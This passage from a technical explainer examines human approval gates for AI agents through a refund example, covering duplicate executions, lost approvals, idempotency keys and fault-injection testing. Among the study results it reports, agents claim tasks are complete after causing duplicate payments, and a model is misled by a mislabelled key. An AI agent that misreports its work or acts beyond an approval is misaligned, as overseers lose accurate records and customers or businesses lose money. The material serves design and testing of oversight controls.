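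The newer design in TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* needs no storage on the server, because the browser sends back the whole message history and the server rebuilds the paused call from it. But without storage, the server can't tell whether somebody has already used an approval in that history. An old browser tab could send the same approval again, so the payment code needs its own list of used approvals.

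The software may also change during the wait. CloudWeGo's manual for its *Eino* agent framework tells developers to keep the graph exactly the same between pause and resumption, because resuming a run restores only its data. If the retailer releases a new version on Saturday, it should finish Friday's runs on the old version or ask the manager again.

### An approved tool that ran twice

The developer guide *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026) describes a serious defect in Microsoft's framework, tracked as issue 6851, that affects agents on Foundry, Microsoft's managed service for running them. A person approves a tool call and the tool runs correctly. Later in the same conversation, the person sends an unrelated message, and the tool runs again without a new approval or any visible sign. At the retailer, the agent could send the customer a second $1,000 in response to a question about the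 delivery date of another order.

To continue a conversation, the application can include the previous response's identifier in a new request. If that response had handled an approval, the service ran the approved tool again, whatever the new message was about. Calling the service directly, without the user-interface software, reproduced the fault, which showed that it was in the hosting layer.

The guide's workaround is to discard the identifier after any turn that handled an approval. The next turn starts without the link, so the agent loses a little of its memory of the conversation. The guide also includes a regression test that approves a call once, sends several unrelated messages, and checks that the effect happened exactly once. Developers should remove the workaround only when Microsoft has closed the issue and the test passes without it.

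The issue was still open in July 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that hosted agents were generally available. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the official notes for releases between 1 October and 13 November, doesn't mention the issue by number but lists many changes to approvals. From version 1.20.0, the Python edition treats a tool call with a matching result as finished, and fails closed if it can't connect an approval to its request. Version 1.26.0 ties approvals to a stored copy of the call. One of these changes may have fixed the defect, but a team can only be sure by running the regression test on its own version.

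An earlier change, *Python: Additional bug fix for declarative workflows* (peibekwe, 2026), addressed a related weakness in another part of the framework, where workflows written as configuration resume approved calls. Previously, each step saved the details of the pending call in its own state and read them back after the approval. If two refunds were waiting at the same step, one set of details could overwrite the other, and approving a $40 refund might release $1,000. Since June 2026, the step has taken the tool's inputs from the approved request itself. The new tests cover several approvals that are pending at once and answered out of order.

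### Guarded Commits

That change ties an approval to an action, but the manager also approved the refund based on specific evidence and rules. In Microsoft's .NET libraries, *ToolApprovalResponseContent.cs* defines an approval response as the request's identifier, a yes or no, and the tool call. This identifies the refund but doesn't record which photos the manager saw or which refund policy applied.

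Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a fuller approval record and a final check against it. Their main example is an agent that merges code, but for the refund the design would work as follows:

1. A program called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the refund. It fixes the version of the company's policy and the current end of the ledger, a log that programs can add to but not alter.
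2. A validator examines the plan and works out which approval each route to the payment requires.
3. The manager sees a fixed bundle of evidence, such as the photos, the order and the proposed amount, and approves, edits or rejects the refund.
4. The system adds a record to the ledger with the evidence, the manager's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time, and a hash of the refund. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one.
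5. A small program called the adapter, which alone holds the credential for the payment service, checks the record and makes the payment.

The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What the adapter checks | A refund it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The steps taken form a valid route through the plan and include the approval that route requires | The run reached the payment without going through the manager |
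| Policy and ledger | The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | The approval dates from an earlier transaction under an older policy |
| Identity | The hash of the pending refund matches the approved one | The amount changed from $1,000 to $1,100 |
| Reuse or automation | Any reused approval or automatic rule has passed its own checks | The approval came from a manager who no longer has authority over refunds |

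If the manager edits a $4,000 proposal down to $1,000, the record holds hashes of the original proposal, the edit and the resulting proposal, and the adapter pays only the $1,000. If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment, and the refund goes back for validation or a new review.

These checks are useful only if every refund has to go through the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a code merge used to hold the credential for it, so the same person approved and performed the merge. Now an agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere. The retailer could give the adapter a short-lived token that works for one refund, or block the agent's network access to the payment service. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so the design wouldn't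 constrain them without such changes.

### Reusing an approval

Guarded Commits also lets the system reuse an earlier decision, but only if the policy version is the same, the new request exactly matches the old one after details such as line endings are standardized, and the original reviewer still has the required authority. The system then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. These conditions are much stricter than the "trust" answer in Strands Agents, which covers all later calls to the same tool in a session.

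Reusing approvals is still unsuitable for refunds. An identical request for the same order is more likely to be a duplicate than a request for a second refund the retailer owes. If the matching rule doesn't check whether the customer has already received the money, the system could find the old approval, write a valid new record and pay again. The retailer can avoid this by requiring a new decision for every refund.

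The replay of old reviews in *Guarded Commits* shows how much depends on the rule for matching a later request to an earlier one. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 public records of people reviewing agents' code changes, machine translations on Wikipedia and suggestions from a writing assistant. Whenever a later request matched an earlier one, they applied the earlier decision and compared it with what the person had decided on the later request.

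Reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews for code, because matches were rare. For the writing assistant it would have avoided 72%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the recorded ones. The writing assistant's matching rule compared the preceding text and the prompt template, but not the suggestion itself. For translations, reuse would have avoided 17% of reviews, and about 32% of the reused decisions differed. A further rule skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk translations, and about 63% of the extra skips disagreed with the human decision. Disagreement doesn't prove that the reused decision was wrong, since people also disagree with each other, but these rates are far too high for payments.

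The evidence for the rest of the design is weaker. In a test, the validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan whose approval was missing, of the wrong kind, or present on only some routes. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated all 999 plans themselves, and none contained a loop. In the replay, all 252,386 records that included the reviewed item reproduced its recorded hash. This shows that the software can rebuild what people reviewed, but a hash of unchanged data should match. None of the public records included proof of the reviewer's authority, and nobody tried to bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues have not compared the design with an approval system in real use, so it is unclear whether it would prevent more mistakes than existing controls.

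### When a valid approval is out of date

A refund can meet all four conditions when it should no longer go out. For example, a colleague may have refunded the chair at the shop counter on Saturday. On Monday, the adapter would still find a matching hash and a valid approval, because it compares the refund with the record and doesn't recheck the order. The transaction also keeps Friday's version of the refund policy, even if the retailer tightens the policy on Saturday. That makes the decision easier to audit, but it is a problem if the retailer made the change to stop fraud.

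Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, produced failures of this kind with Agno in a simulated bank. In four cases, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Before the run resumed, another authorized payment left too little for both the transfer and the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases, with each of the three models in the study. In another four cases, the person sent a message withdrawing the approval and approving a different transfer. The message was in the conversation, but nothing had cancelled the pending approval, and the original transfer ran before the agent had processed the message. This happened in all four cases with every model.

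The retailer's adapter should therefore read the order again immediately before paying. If a relevant fact has changed, it should ask the manager again. Each approval should also have an expiry time, to limit how long an overlooked approval remains usable. Expiry alone wouldn't have helped in the bank, where the conditions could change within minutes. Withdrawing an approval has to change the stored approval, because a message to the agent might arrive too late.

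### Coverage and single use

Drawing the refund process as a graph makes it easier to check that the gate covers every route to the payment. The simplified graph below has two additions that a developer might make to keep refunds moving when something breaks:

```
proposed --> checked --> manager --> payment --> done
                |                     ^ | ^
                +--> overnight batch -+ +-+
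                     (fallback)         (retry)
```

The fallback sends refunds to an overnight batch, which pays them, when the approval service is down. The retry repeats the payment if the payment service doesn't reply in time.

A program can test coverage by exploring the graph without going past the manager. If it still reaches the payment, a route around the gate exists:

```python
def covered(graph, start="proposed", gate="manager", action="payment"):
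    seen, todo = set(), [start]
    while todo:
        step = todo.pop()
        if step == gate or step in seen:
            continue                  # never go past the gate
        seen.add(step)
        todo.extend(graph.get(step, []))
    return action not in seen
```

With the fallback, the search goes from "proposed" to "checked" to "overnight batch" to "payment", so the function returns `False`. With only the retry, the search stops at the manager and the function returns `True`, but a run can still go from the manager to the payment and then repeat the payment twice. If the service paid all three times and only its replies were lost, the customer receives $3,000 on one approval for $1,000.

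Coverage requires every payment to have an approval. Single use requires that no two payments share one. The two additions each break a different requirement:

| Design | Does every payment have an approval? | Does each approval pay at most once? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | Yes | Yes |
| Fallback through the overnight batch | No | Yes |
| Retry of the payment | Yes | No |
| Retry that goes back to the manager | Yes | Yes |

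The last design meets both requirements but can still pay the customer twice, because the manager may approve again without knowing that the first payment went through. Preventing this requires an idempotency key or a check of the payment service's records.

Guarded Commits uses a validator to check coverage and an adapter to enforce single use. The validator can't read a plan with a loop, so a developer has to write out a loop of up to three attempts as three separate payment steps. The validator would accept all three because they come after the manager's approval. The adapter then accepts each decision only once per transaction. A retailer without such a system could mark the approval as used with the same kind of conditional database update that settles a late answer.

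It also matters when the scaffold marks the approval as used. According to Releasebot, the .NET edition of Microsoft's framework has, since October 2026, marked a stored approval as used only if the run succeeds. This preserves the manager's decision if a run crashes before the payment, but it may also leave the approval available for another attempt if the run crashes after the payment.

A graph can also omit routes that exist in the running software. For example, until January 2026, Agno's setting for requiring confirmation did not apply correctly to tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A developer who drew the graph from the settings would have shown a gate in front of those tools. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) describes the fix.

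A workflow can also go through the approval gate and still ignore the answer. Deng and colleagues tested 59 public workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations, by approving and then rejecting the same action. Four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of them never checked the answer. One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four would pass a test that only checks whether a gate is present. The coverage function above would also miss the fault, because it treats any visit to the manager as an approval.

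### Approved work left undone

A gate can also fail by losing work that the manager approved. To measure both kinds of failure, Deng and colleagues set up 100 cases in a simulated online shop and ran each twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They did this with three models and judged the results by the shop's database instead of by what the agent wrote.

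| Model | Rejected actions that took effect | Approved actions left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The zero for rejected actions is reassuring, though with 100 cases per model the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. That zero would mean little without the other column, because an agent that does nothing also carries out no rejected actions.

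Four of the seven unfinished cases were GPT-6.1-Sol's and three were Claude Haiku 5.5's. GPT-6.1-Sol confused a customer's profile address with an order's address in one case. In another, it made one of two approved cancellations and asked again about the other. In a third, it reopened two address changes that the person had already approved. In the fourth, it discovered a price difference and asked the person to confirm it, which was arguably correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked for further confirmation in two cases and lost track of an approved exchange after a delay in the third.

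In a larger set of 3,300 approved runs, 68 (2.1%) did not finish. Giving the agent a running list of what the person had approved and what the agent had completed seemed to help, since all 450 runs with the list finished. But those runs covered only 30 tasks, and the improvement could be due to chance.

The frameworks lost far more approved work than the models did. CrewAI dropped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it still had the approvals and the business data. This happened when a run paused where parallel branches joined or where the workflow chose its next step. When the run resumed, CrewAI no longer listed the approved step as work to do. After Deng and colleagues fixed how it tracked pending steps, all 672 actions ran. The experiment replayed 42 tasks in many combinations, so the 50% loss rate reflects the layouts they tested, not how often CrewAI loses work in practice.

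When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's agent development kit ran only one of them. This happened in all three tasks and with every model. Both cancellations ran when the person approved them in separate replies. If a retailer's manager approves refunds in batches, some of the approved refunds could fail to go out for the same reason.

Microsoft's framework has a similar defect, issue 6652, which was open in mid-2026. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* explains that the standard connector between the user interface and a hosted agent handles the approval itself and never forwards it. The manager clicks "approve" and receives a normal reply, but the tool doesn't run.

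For the retailer, these failures are easier to notice than a missing approval, because a customer who is still waiting for $1,000 will eventually complain. The company can find them sooner if its comparison of payments and approvals also lists every approval with no payment after, say, an hour. Staff should check the payment service before they ask the manager again. A stalled run may still hold the first approval, and if it resumes after a second request has gone through, the customer gets two refunds.

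## When an approved action is interrupted

On Monday the manager approves the $1,000 refund for the broken chair. The scaffold sends it to the payment service and waits 30 seconds, but no reply comes. The timeout doesn't show whether the service has paid, and the request may even be sitting in a queue and go through a minute later. Any fixed response is wrong in at least one case:

| What the scaffold does | The request got lost | The service paid, but the reply got lost | The request is still in a queue |
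|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | The customer gets $1,000 | The customer gets $2,000 | The customer gets $2,000 |
| Assumes it worked | The customer gets nothing, but the records show a payment | Correct | Correct once the request goes through |
| Stops and records a failure | The customer gets nothing | The customer has $1,000, but the records show no payment | The same, a minute later |

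Payment services catch some duplicate refunds. According to Stripe's documentation, *Create a refund*, a refund can't exceed what is left of the original charge, so a second refund of the full $4,000 would fail. But a company can refund a charge in parts, so Stripe could accept the $1,000 refund four times. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* gives the example of a merchant who means to refund one $25 item but accidentally sends the request twice and pays out $50.

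### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the scaffold sends with the refund request so that the payment service issues the refund only once, even if the request is repeated. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the service saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns that response for any repeat. The service rejects a repeat that has the same key but a different amount.

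```python
key = approvals.get_or_create_key(approval_id)   # saved before the first attempt
for attempt in range(5):
    try:
        return payment_service.refund(order=8812, amount=1000, key=key)
    except Timeout:
        time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
mark_unknown(approval_id)                        # not "failed"
```

Resending the refund request with the same key is safe in all three cases. If the original request got lost, the retry issues the refund. If the service has already issued the refund, the retry returns the original confirmation. If the original request is still running, Stripe may report a conflict, and the scaffold should wait and try again with the same key.

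The scaffold has to save the key before the first attempt, because if a restarted run generates a new key, its request will look like a new refund. Every service between the agent and Stripe has to pass the key on, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* advises. If the retailer's own refund service is one of them and creates a new key for every call, the customer can still get $2,000.

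Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that the older version of its interface keeps them for at least 24 hours, and that reusing a key after Stripe has deleted it can start a new payment. The newer version has a 30-day window. On the older version, a refund that times out on Friday evening may be unsafe to retry on Monday, even with the original key. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and investigate, and to contact its support team before repeating a payment whose outcome they can't establish.

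Even with a key, the retailer can't always tell whether a refund went out. If the older interface returns error 500, a general server error, the refund may or may not have been made. Stripe saves that error and returns it on every retry with the same key, so retrying won't pay the customer twice, but it also won't show whether the first attempt worked.

Wix offers a condition as an alternative to a key. The request can include the amount already refunded on the charge, and Wix rejects the request if that amount is wrong. The retailer would send "refund $1,000, with $0 refunded so far", and a duplicate would fail because the total would by then be $1,000. The condition would also block the request if a colleague had already made a refund on the same charge, which a key would not do. But a retry has to repeat the original figure. If the scaffold looks up the new total and sends that instead,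 Wix accepts the request and the customer gets another $1,000.

### Checking before trying again

If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the scaffold can ask it whether the refund exists and send it again only if it doesn't. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this. Nine models worked with simulated services for billing, e-mail, tickets and similar tasks, in a study of 25,930 runs. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models usually checked before retrying, which worked for some faults and not for others:

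| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned error 500 | 8% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When a request was delayed, the agents checked whether it had gone through, found no sign of it and sent it again. The original then went through as well. When the network delivered a request twice, the agents saw a normal success and had no reason to check.

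Better checking can't solve the problem of late requests. Li proves this with an argument that also applies to the refund. Suppose a scaffold always gets the refund paid when the original request is lost. It must then resend the request at some point, say after ten minutes. If the original request instead takes 11 minutes to arrive, every check during the first ten gives the same result as if it had been lost. The scaffold therefore resends the request, and a minute later the original goes through too.

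The argument fails if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the scaffold can wait that long before checking. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Using a small program to attach idempotency keys raised the success rate to 94% and took a minute and a half. In the wider experiment, making every service accept keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first attempt without a key.

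Being able to check whether an action went through can do harm if it gives an agent false confidence. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but not protect with a key, compared with 13% of actions that they couldn't look up. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked a simulated operator, who always knew whether it had gone through. A real operator would have to find out, but could wait longer than the agent did.

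The lookup also has to identify the right refund, because a single $1,000 refund on the order could be the agent's or the colleague's. Stripe recommends that companies store their own identifier with each object they create, and the approval's number would work well as that identifier.

### Preventing duplicates and recovering

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured separately whether an action happened twice and whether the software could establish what had happened. Xu built a scaffold and a target database, then deliberately caused errors during tests, a method called fault injection. The target recorded every effect itself, so the results didn't depend on the scaffold's own records.

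The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one status to another. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases in advance and gave the same responses to every version of the scaffold. The ten classes of fault were:

- an invalid or outdated authorization
- a crash after the scaffold had reserved the action
- a crash just before the effect
- a lost or delayed response
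- a crash after the effect, before the scaffold had recorded it
- a failure to save the evidence
- a failure to record completion
- a pause or forced stop
- a repeated request
- altered evidence

Xu tested four versions of the scaffold against these faults. The fail-open version ran actions even without valid authorization. The fail-closed version rejected them but kept no lasting record of its actions. A third version added saved authorizations and an ordinary log. The full version also recorded each action in a ledger before sending it, used keys that the target honoured, and checked the target after a crash to settle uncertain actions (reconciliation). It marked an action as complete only after saving tamper-evident proof. Xu then ran three ablation tests, which removed parts of the full version.

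The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts below are for each platform:

| Outcome | Simpler versions | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect despite invalid authorization | Fail-open: 100 of 100; the other two: 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Repeated effect after a crash or repeated request | 117 of 200 each | 0 of 200 |
| Repeated effect after a lost or delayed response | 66 of 100 each | 0 of 100 |

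The figures for lost and delayed responses come from supplementary trials. Xu couldn't confirm that those faults had occurred in the original trials, so after seeing the first results, Xu ran new trials with added checks.

The ablations support the paper's title. Without reconciliation, the scaffold produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine what had happened after any of 100 crashes that followed an effect. At the retailer, the customer would have the $1,000 while the records still showed the refund as open, and somebody might eventually request another. Without the ledger and the functions that depended on it, the scaffold again produced no duplicates, but all 170 effects in the relevant trials lacked a final record. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. Without protection on evidence, the scaffold missed all 89 alterations that the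 full version detected.

The supplement shows that the simpler versions repeated every new alert and every ticket update, but no change of case status. The target accepted a status change only if the case was still in its earlier status, so the second request failed. Wix's condition gives the same protection. The counts overstate the harm somewhat, because updating a ticket twice may have the same result as updating it once.

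### What the safeguards cost

| Version | Windows, actions per second | Linux, actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 20.6 | 318.8 |
| Fail-closed | 21.5 | 319.2 |
| Fail-closed with saved authorizations and a log | 11.7 | 163.2 |
| Full | 3.0 | 41.9 |

A gate that only rejected invalid authorizations was not measurably slower than one that failed open, so performance is a poor reason to let a gate fail open. The full version ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open speed. On Windows, its median time per action was about 91 milliseconds longer, and its 95th percentile was 1.3 seconds longer.

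The delay hardly matters for refunds, because three actions a second is 10,800 an hour and the retailer's manager sees about six an hour. It would slow a coding agent that makes thousands of small edits, so a team might use the full set of safeguards only for actions that need approval.

The loss of reliability is more worrying. When Xu made evidence fail to save, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it saved the evidence after sending the action and didn't mark the action complete without it. A full disk at the retailer could therefore leave a series of refunds paid but still open. Saving the approval, amount and key before the payment would reduce this risk, since only the confirmation would then be missing. The scaffold could also stop sending refunds as soon as it can't save evidence, because each one would need sorting out later.

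The zeros in Xu's results show that the mechanisms worked as designed, but they are weak evidence of how often real payments go wrong. Xu tested one scaffold on single machines against a target built for the study, which always honoured its keys. The thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, and the two platforms ran the same software. The ledger ablation removed several functions at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Some of the simpler versions' failures were inevitable because those versions had no way to recover.

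### Leaving the retry to the model

If the scaffold passes the timeout to the model, the model has to decide whether to retry and with which key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this decision on its own. The prompt said that a software task, such as creating an issue or publishing a release, had timed out and that a lookup had found nothing, but that the lookup might be out of date. It also gave the original key and explained that the service would apply a request with that key only once, so the right answer was to retry with it.

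Some prompts also showed a second key that was invalid for the task, and its description strongly affected whether GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", the model reused the valid key in 39 of 40. The description of the valid key stayed the same. New wordings gave a similar gap, with 27 of 120 decisions correct for phrases such as "Possible recovery key" and 113 of 120 for neutral ones.

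Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time in the original test. "Recovery key" is also a misleading name for a key that won't work. The test covered only four invented tasks with one decision each, and it doesn't show how often agents encounter stray keys in practice. But a payment shouldn't depend on how a log line describes a key. The scaffold can attach the key from the approval record without involving the model.

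Liu and colleagues also offer a useful rule that a retry is justified only if a valid key prevents a second effect, or if there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. A retry that meets neither condition counts as a mistake even if it turns out well. Looking for the original refund and finding nothing therefore doesn't justify sending it again.

The model's own account usually won't reveal the mistake either. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs where they had caused a duplicate.

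### What one approval covers

The manager approved one payment of $1,000. Whether that permits a second request after a timeout depends on the design of the gate.

*HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes that an approval should let the system send one exact action once. The system permanently marks the permission as used just before sending. If no reply arrives, it records the outcome as unknown and holds back any conflicting work until it finds evidence of what happened. A deliberate repeat needs a new authorization linked to the old one. The drawback is that a crash between marking and sending leaves an approved refund unsent. Majid hasn't tested the design, but *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a working system that also treats the permission as used when the outcome is uncertain. In a test with a simulated target, a retry after a lost response didn't send the action again.

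Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, instead limit how many times an action takes effect. Their system also records the permission as in use before sending, but it can repeat the request under the same approval with the same key. If the payment service honours the key, the customer gets the money once and the manager doesn't have to do anything. If the service doesn't support keys, the guarantee fails, and sending only once is the safer rule.

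Under either rule, a timeout must not make the approval available for a new refund. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows a permission to be restored only after confirmation that the action never started, and a missing reply doesn't count as confirmation.

The agent may also propose the refund again after a timeout, as if it were new. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* reports that in 10,152 simulated runs with uncertain outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time, and 58% of the time after a lost confirmation. A system that tracked only individual permission tokens issued a new token for every such proposal. At the retailer, a new approval would come with a new key, so the payment service would treat the repeat as a separate refund. The approval service should therefore recognize the repeat and return the existing record. In the study, recording and using a permission took 0.92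 milliseconds on average, so this check need not be slow.

A retry may issue the refund, so the scaffold should check before each one that the approval is still valid. If the approval has expired or the manager has withdrawn it, the scaffold should stop retrying, but it still has to find out whether an earlier attempt went through.

For the refund, these rules lead to the following decisions:

| What the retailer knows | What to do | Ask the manager again? |
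|---|---|---|
| The service has paid the refund | Record the payment | No |
| The first attempt failed and can't take effect later | Send the refund again; a new key is safe here | Only if the approval is no longer valid |
| The outcome is unknown, and the key still works | Send the same refund with the same key | Only if the approval is no longer valid |
| The outcome is unknown, and there is no working key | Hold other refunds on the order while staff investigate | Yes, before any second payment |
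| The outcome is unknown, and the amount needs to change | Settle the first attempt, then propose the new refund | Yes |
| The customer received the money twice | Propose a way to recover the extra $1,000 | Yes |

Recovering the extra money needs separate approval because it is a new action with its own risks, such as charging the wrong card. He and Yu also require separate authorization for any action that reverses an earlier one.

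When the manager must decide on a second payment, the request should include a warning that an earlier $1,000 refund may already have gone out, the time the scaffold submitted it, and what staff have checked since.

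## How faults are injected, and what tests of agents have found

The retailer's approval service may fail only a few times a year, and seldom while a $4,000 refund is waiting. Fault injection, which Xu used to study interrupted actions, lets developers cause such failures deliberately. Engineers have long tested databases and web services this way, and researchers now do the same with AI agents. But most of the agent studies score whether the agent finished its task, so an agent can score well even if its approval gate fails open.

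### Choosing a fault

Netflix's ChaosMonkey program shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the wider practice, chaos engineering, as testing hypotheses about how well a live system withstands faults. The hypothesis is usually about the steady state, a measurement that stays stable while the system works normally. Engineers cause a fault, limit how many users it can harm (the "blast radius"), and compare the affected part of the system with an unaffected part.

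For the refund gate, the hypothesis could be that every large refund has an approval record, whether or not the approval service is running. The team would cut the connection to the approval service for one test customer, using a payment account with no real money. It would also send the same refunds with the connection intact, because a missing record could have another cause, such as a slow database.

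The experiment can find only problems that affect the chosen measurement. If the team counted refunds paid per hour, a gate that fails open would look stable during the outage and one that fails closed would look broken. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly. Its written criteria for each scenario cover which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. A gate that pays refunds without approval during an outage could meet all of these criteria.

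Cutting a connection from outside also leaves many error handlers untested, so Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler. *A Chaos Engineering System* combines the two approaches by applying chaos engineering to exception handlers in Java programs.

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced lineage-driven fault injection in 2015. The method starts from a result and, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, targets the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate that result. Suppose the manager refuses a refund in a normal test and no money is paid out. The tester looks for what prevented the payment, finds that the scaffold had received a refusal message, and runs the test again without that message. If the payment code also requires a stored approval, the refund still doesn't go out, and the tester has to look for a fault that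 defeats both protections.

| Where the tester starts | Example for the refund gate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The running system | Cut the connection to the approval service | Seldom reaches the situations in which a handler fails |
| An error handler | Raise each error that the handler is meant to catch | Misses errors that have no handler |
| A correct result | Remove the message that stopped a refund | Requires knowing what the result depended on |

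### How Wasabi tests retries

Stoica and colleagues found 348 unit tests that concerned retries, only about 0.1% to 0.5% of the unit tests in the systems they studied. Most of these checked little more than whether the right handler caught an exception. Retries are only one kind of error path, but the figure gives a rough idea of how heavily developers concentrate on cases where nothing goes wrong.

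Wasabi, their tool for finding retry bugs, reuses the tests that developers have already written:

1. It searches the source code for loops that start again after an exception and contain the word "retry" in a name or a piece of text. GPT-4 also reads each file to find retries that don't use loops.
2. It runs the whole test suite once to see which tests reach which retries, then assigns each retry to one test. For HBase, this planning cut the number of later test runs from 4,248 to 158.
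3. It restores the normal retry settings. Developers had limited retries to two or fewer in about 10% of the tests that covered them.
4. It runs each chosen test twice and raises an exception just before the operation that the program would retry. In one run it does this once, to see whether the program works correctly after a retry. In the other it does so up to 100 times, to see whether the program pauses between attempts and eventually gives up.
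5. It examines the results with three test oracles, which are rules for deciding whether a run has passed.

| Oracle | When it reports a bug |
|---|---|
| Missing limit | The program retries 100 times or for more than 15 minutes |
| Missing delay | The program doesn't pause between attempts |
| Different exception | The test ends with an exception other than the one that Wasabi raised |

The last oracle is necessary because a crash is often correct. A program that gives up after several attempts should pass the original error on, and about 90% of the crashes Wasabi caused were of this kind. A different error suggests that the handler is broken. In HDFS, Wasabi raised a single network error, and the handler crashed while logging details of an object the program had not yet created. A test of a refund gate has to make a similar distinction, because a gate that correctly fails closed may also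 end the run with an error.

Wasabi also looks for bugs without running the program. GPT-4 checks the code for missing limits and delays, and a separate analysis looks for exceptions that the program retries in most places but not all, or in only a few. Stoica and colleagues examined every report themselves:

| Method | Reports | Judged to be real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection in unit tests | 63 | 42 |
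| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 |
| Comparing how the code treats each exception | 9 | 8 |
| Total, counting shared findings once | 191 | 109 |

Fault injection was right more often than GPT-4, but it could reach only 135 of the 323 retries that Wasabi had identified. It couldn't reach the others because either no existing test ran the code, or the program signalled errors with codes instead of exceptions. Most systems took around ten hours to test.

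Wasabi's oracles would miss some of the worst mistakes at an approval gate. Suppose a developer at the retailer writes this function:

```python
def ask_manager(call):
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return approval_service.ask(call)
        except ConnectionError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    return "approved"          # so that refunds never get stuck
```

If Wasabi raises one exception, the second attempt reaches the manager. If it keeps raising exceptions, the function makes five attempts over 31 seconds and then returns "approved". The function limits its attempts, pauses between them and raises no new exception, so it passes all three oracles even though the retailer pays a refund that nobody approved.

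Wasabi's fault injection also can't show whether the program should have retried at all, because the tool can't distinguish temporary errors from permanent ones. It would therefore miss a scaffold that resends a refused refund, as long as the scaffold paused between attempts and eventually stopped. The comparison of exceptions might find that bug if the scaffold treated refusals as final in most places, but not if it retried them everywhere, because there would be no inconsistency to detect.

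### Faults in an agent's tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A wrapper around the tools made about one call in six go wrong, for example with a timeout, an incomplete answer or a rate limit (a temporary refusal to accept more requests). The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind today's best. A program judged each run by the final state of the simulated data.

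With Gemini, these faults lowered success by 7.5% in a simple scaffold and by 10% in one that also had the model reflect on its failures. The simple scaffold recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflection scaffold from 35 of 52. Gupta also tested the fault types separately and found that rate limits did the most harm, but there were only 80 runs per type, and 75 succeeded with rate limits compared with 77 with a mixture of faults.

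In ReliabilityBench, 79 of 80 runs with timeouts succeeded, but the test can't show whether an agent's retries would repeat an action that had already happened. This is because it injects temporary faults such as timeouts by returning the error message without running the tool. The scoring could also miss a duplicate. In a sample travel task, the program checks only that Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight, so an agent that also booked him on a more expensive one would pass.

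In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their faults on problems developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools through MCP, had a language model classify the failures, and built a program that injects faults in similar proportions. The program sits between the agent and its tools and can return errors, change answers, delay them or never reply. The experiment had 1,350 runs, with 25 tasks, three scaffolds and two open models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

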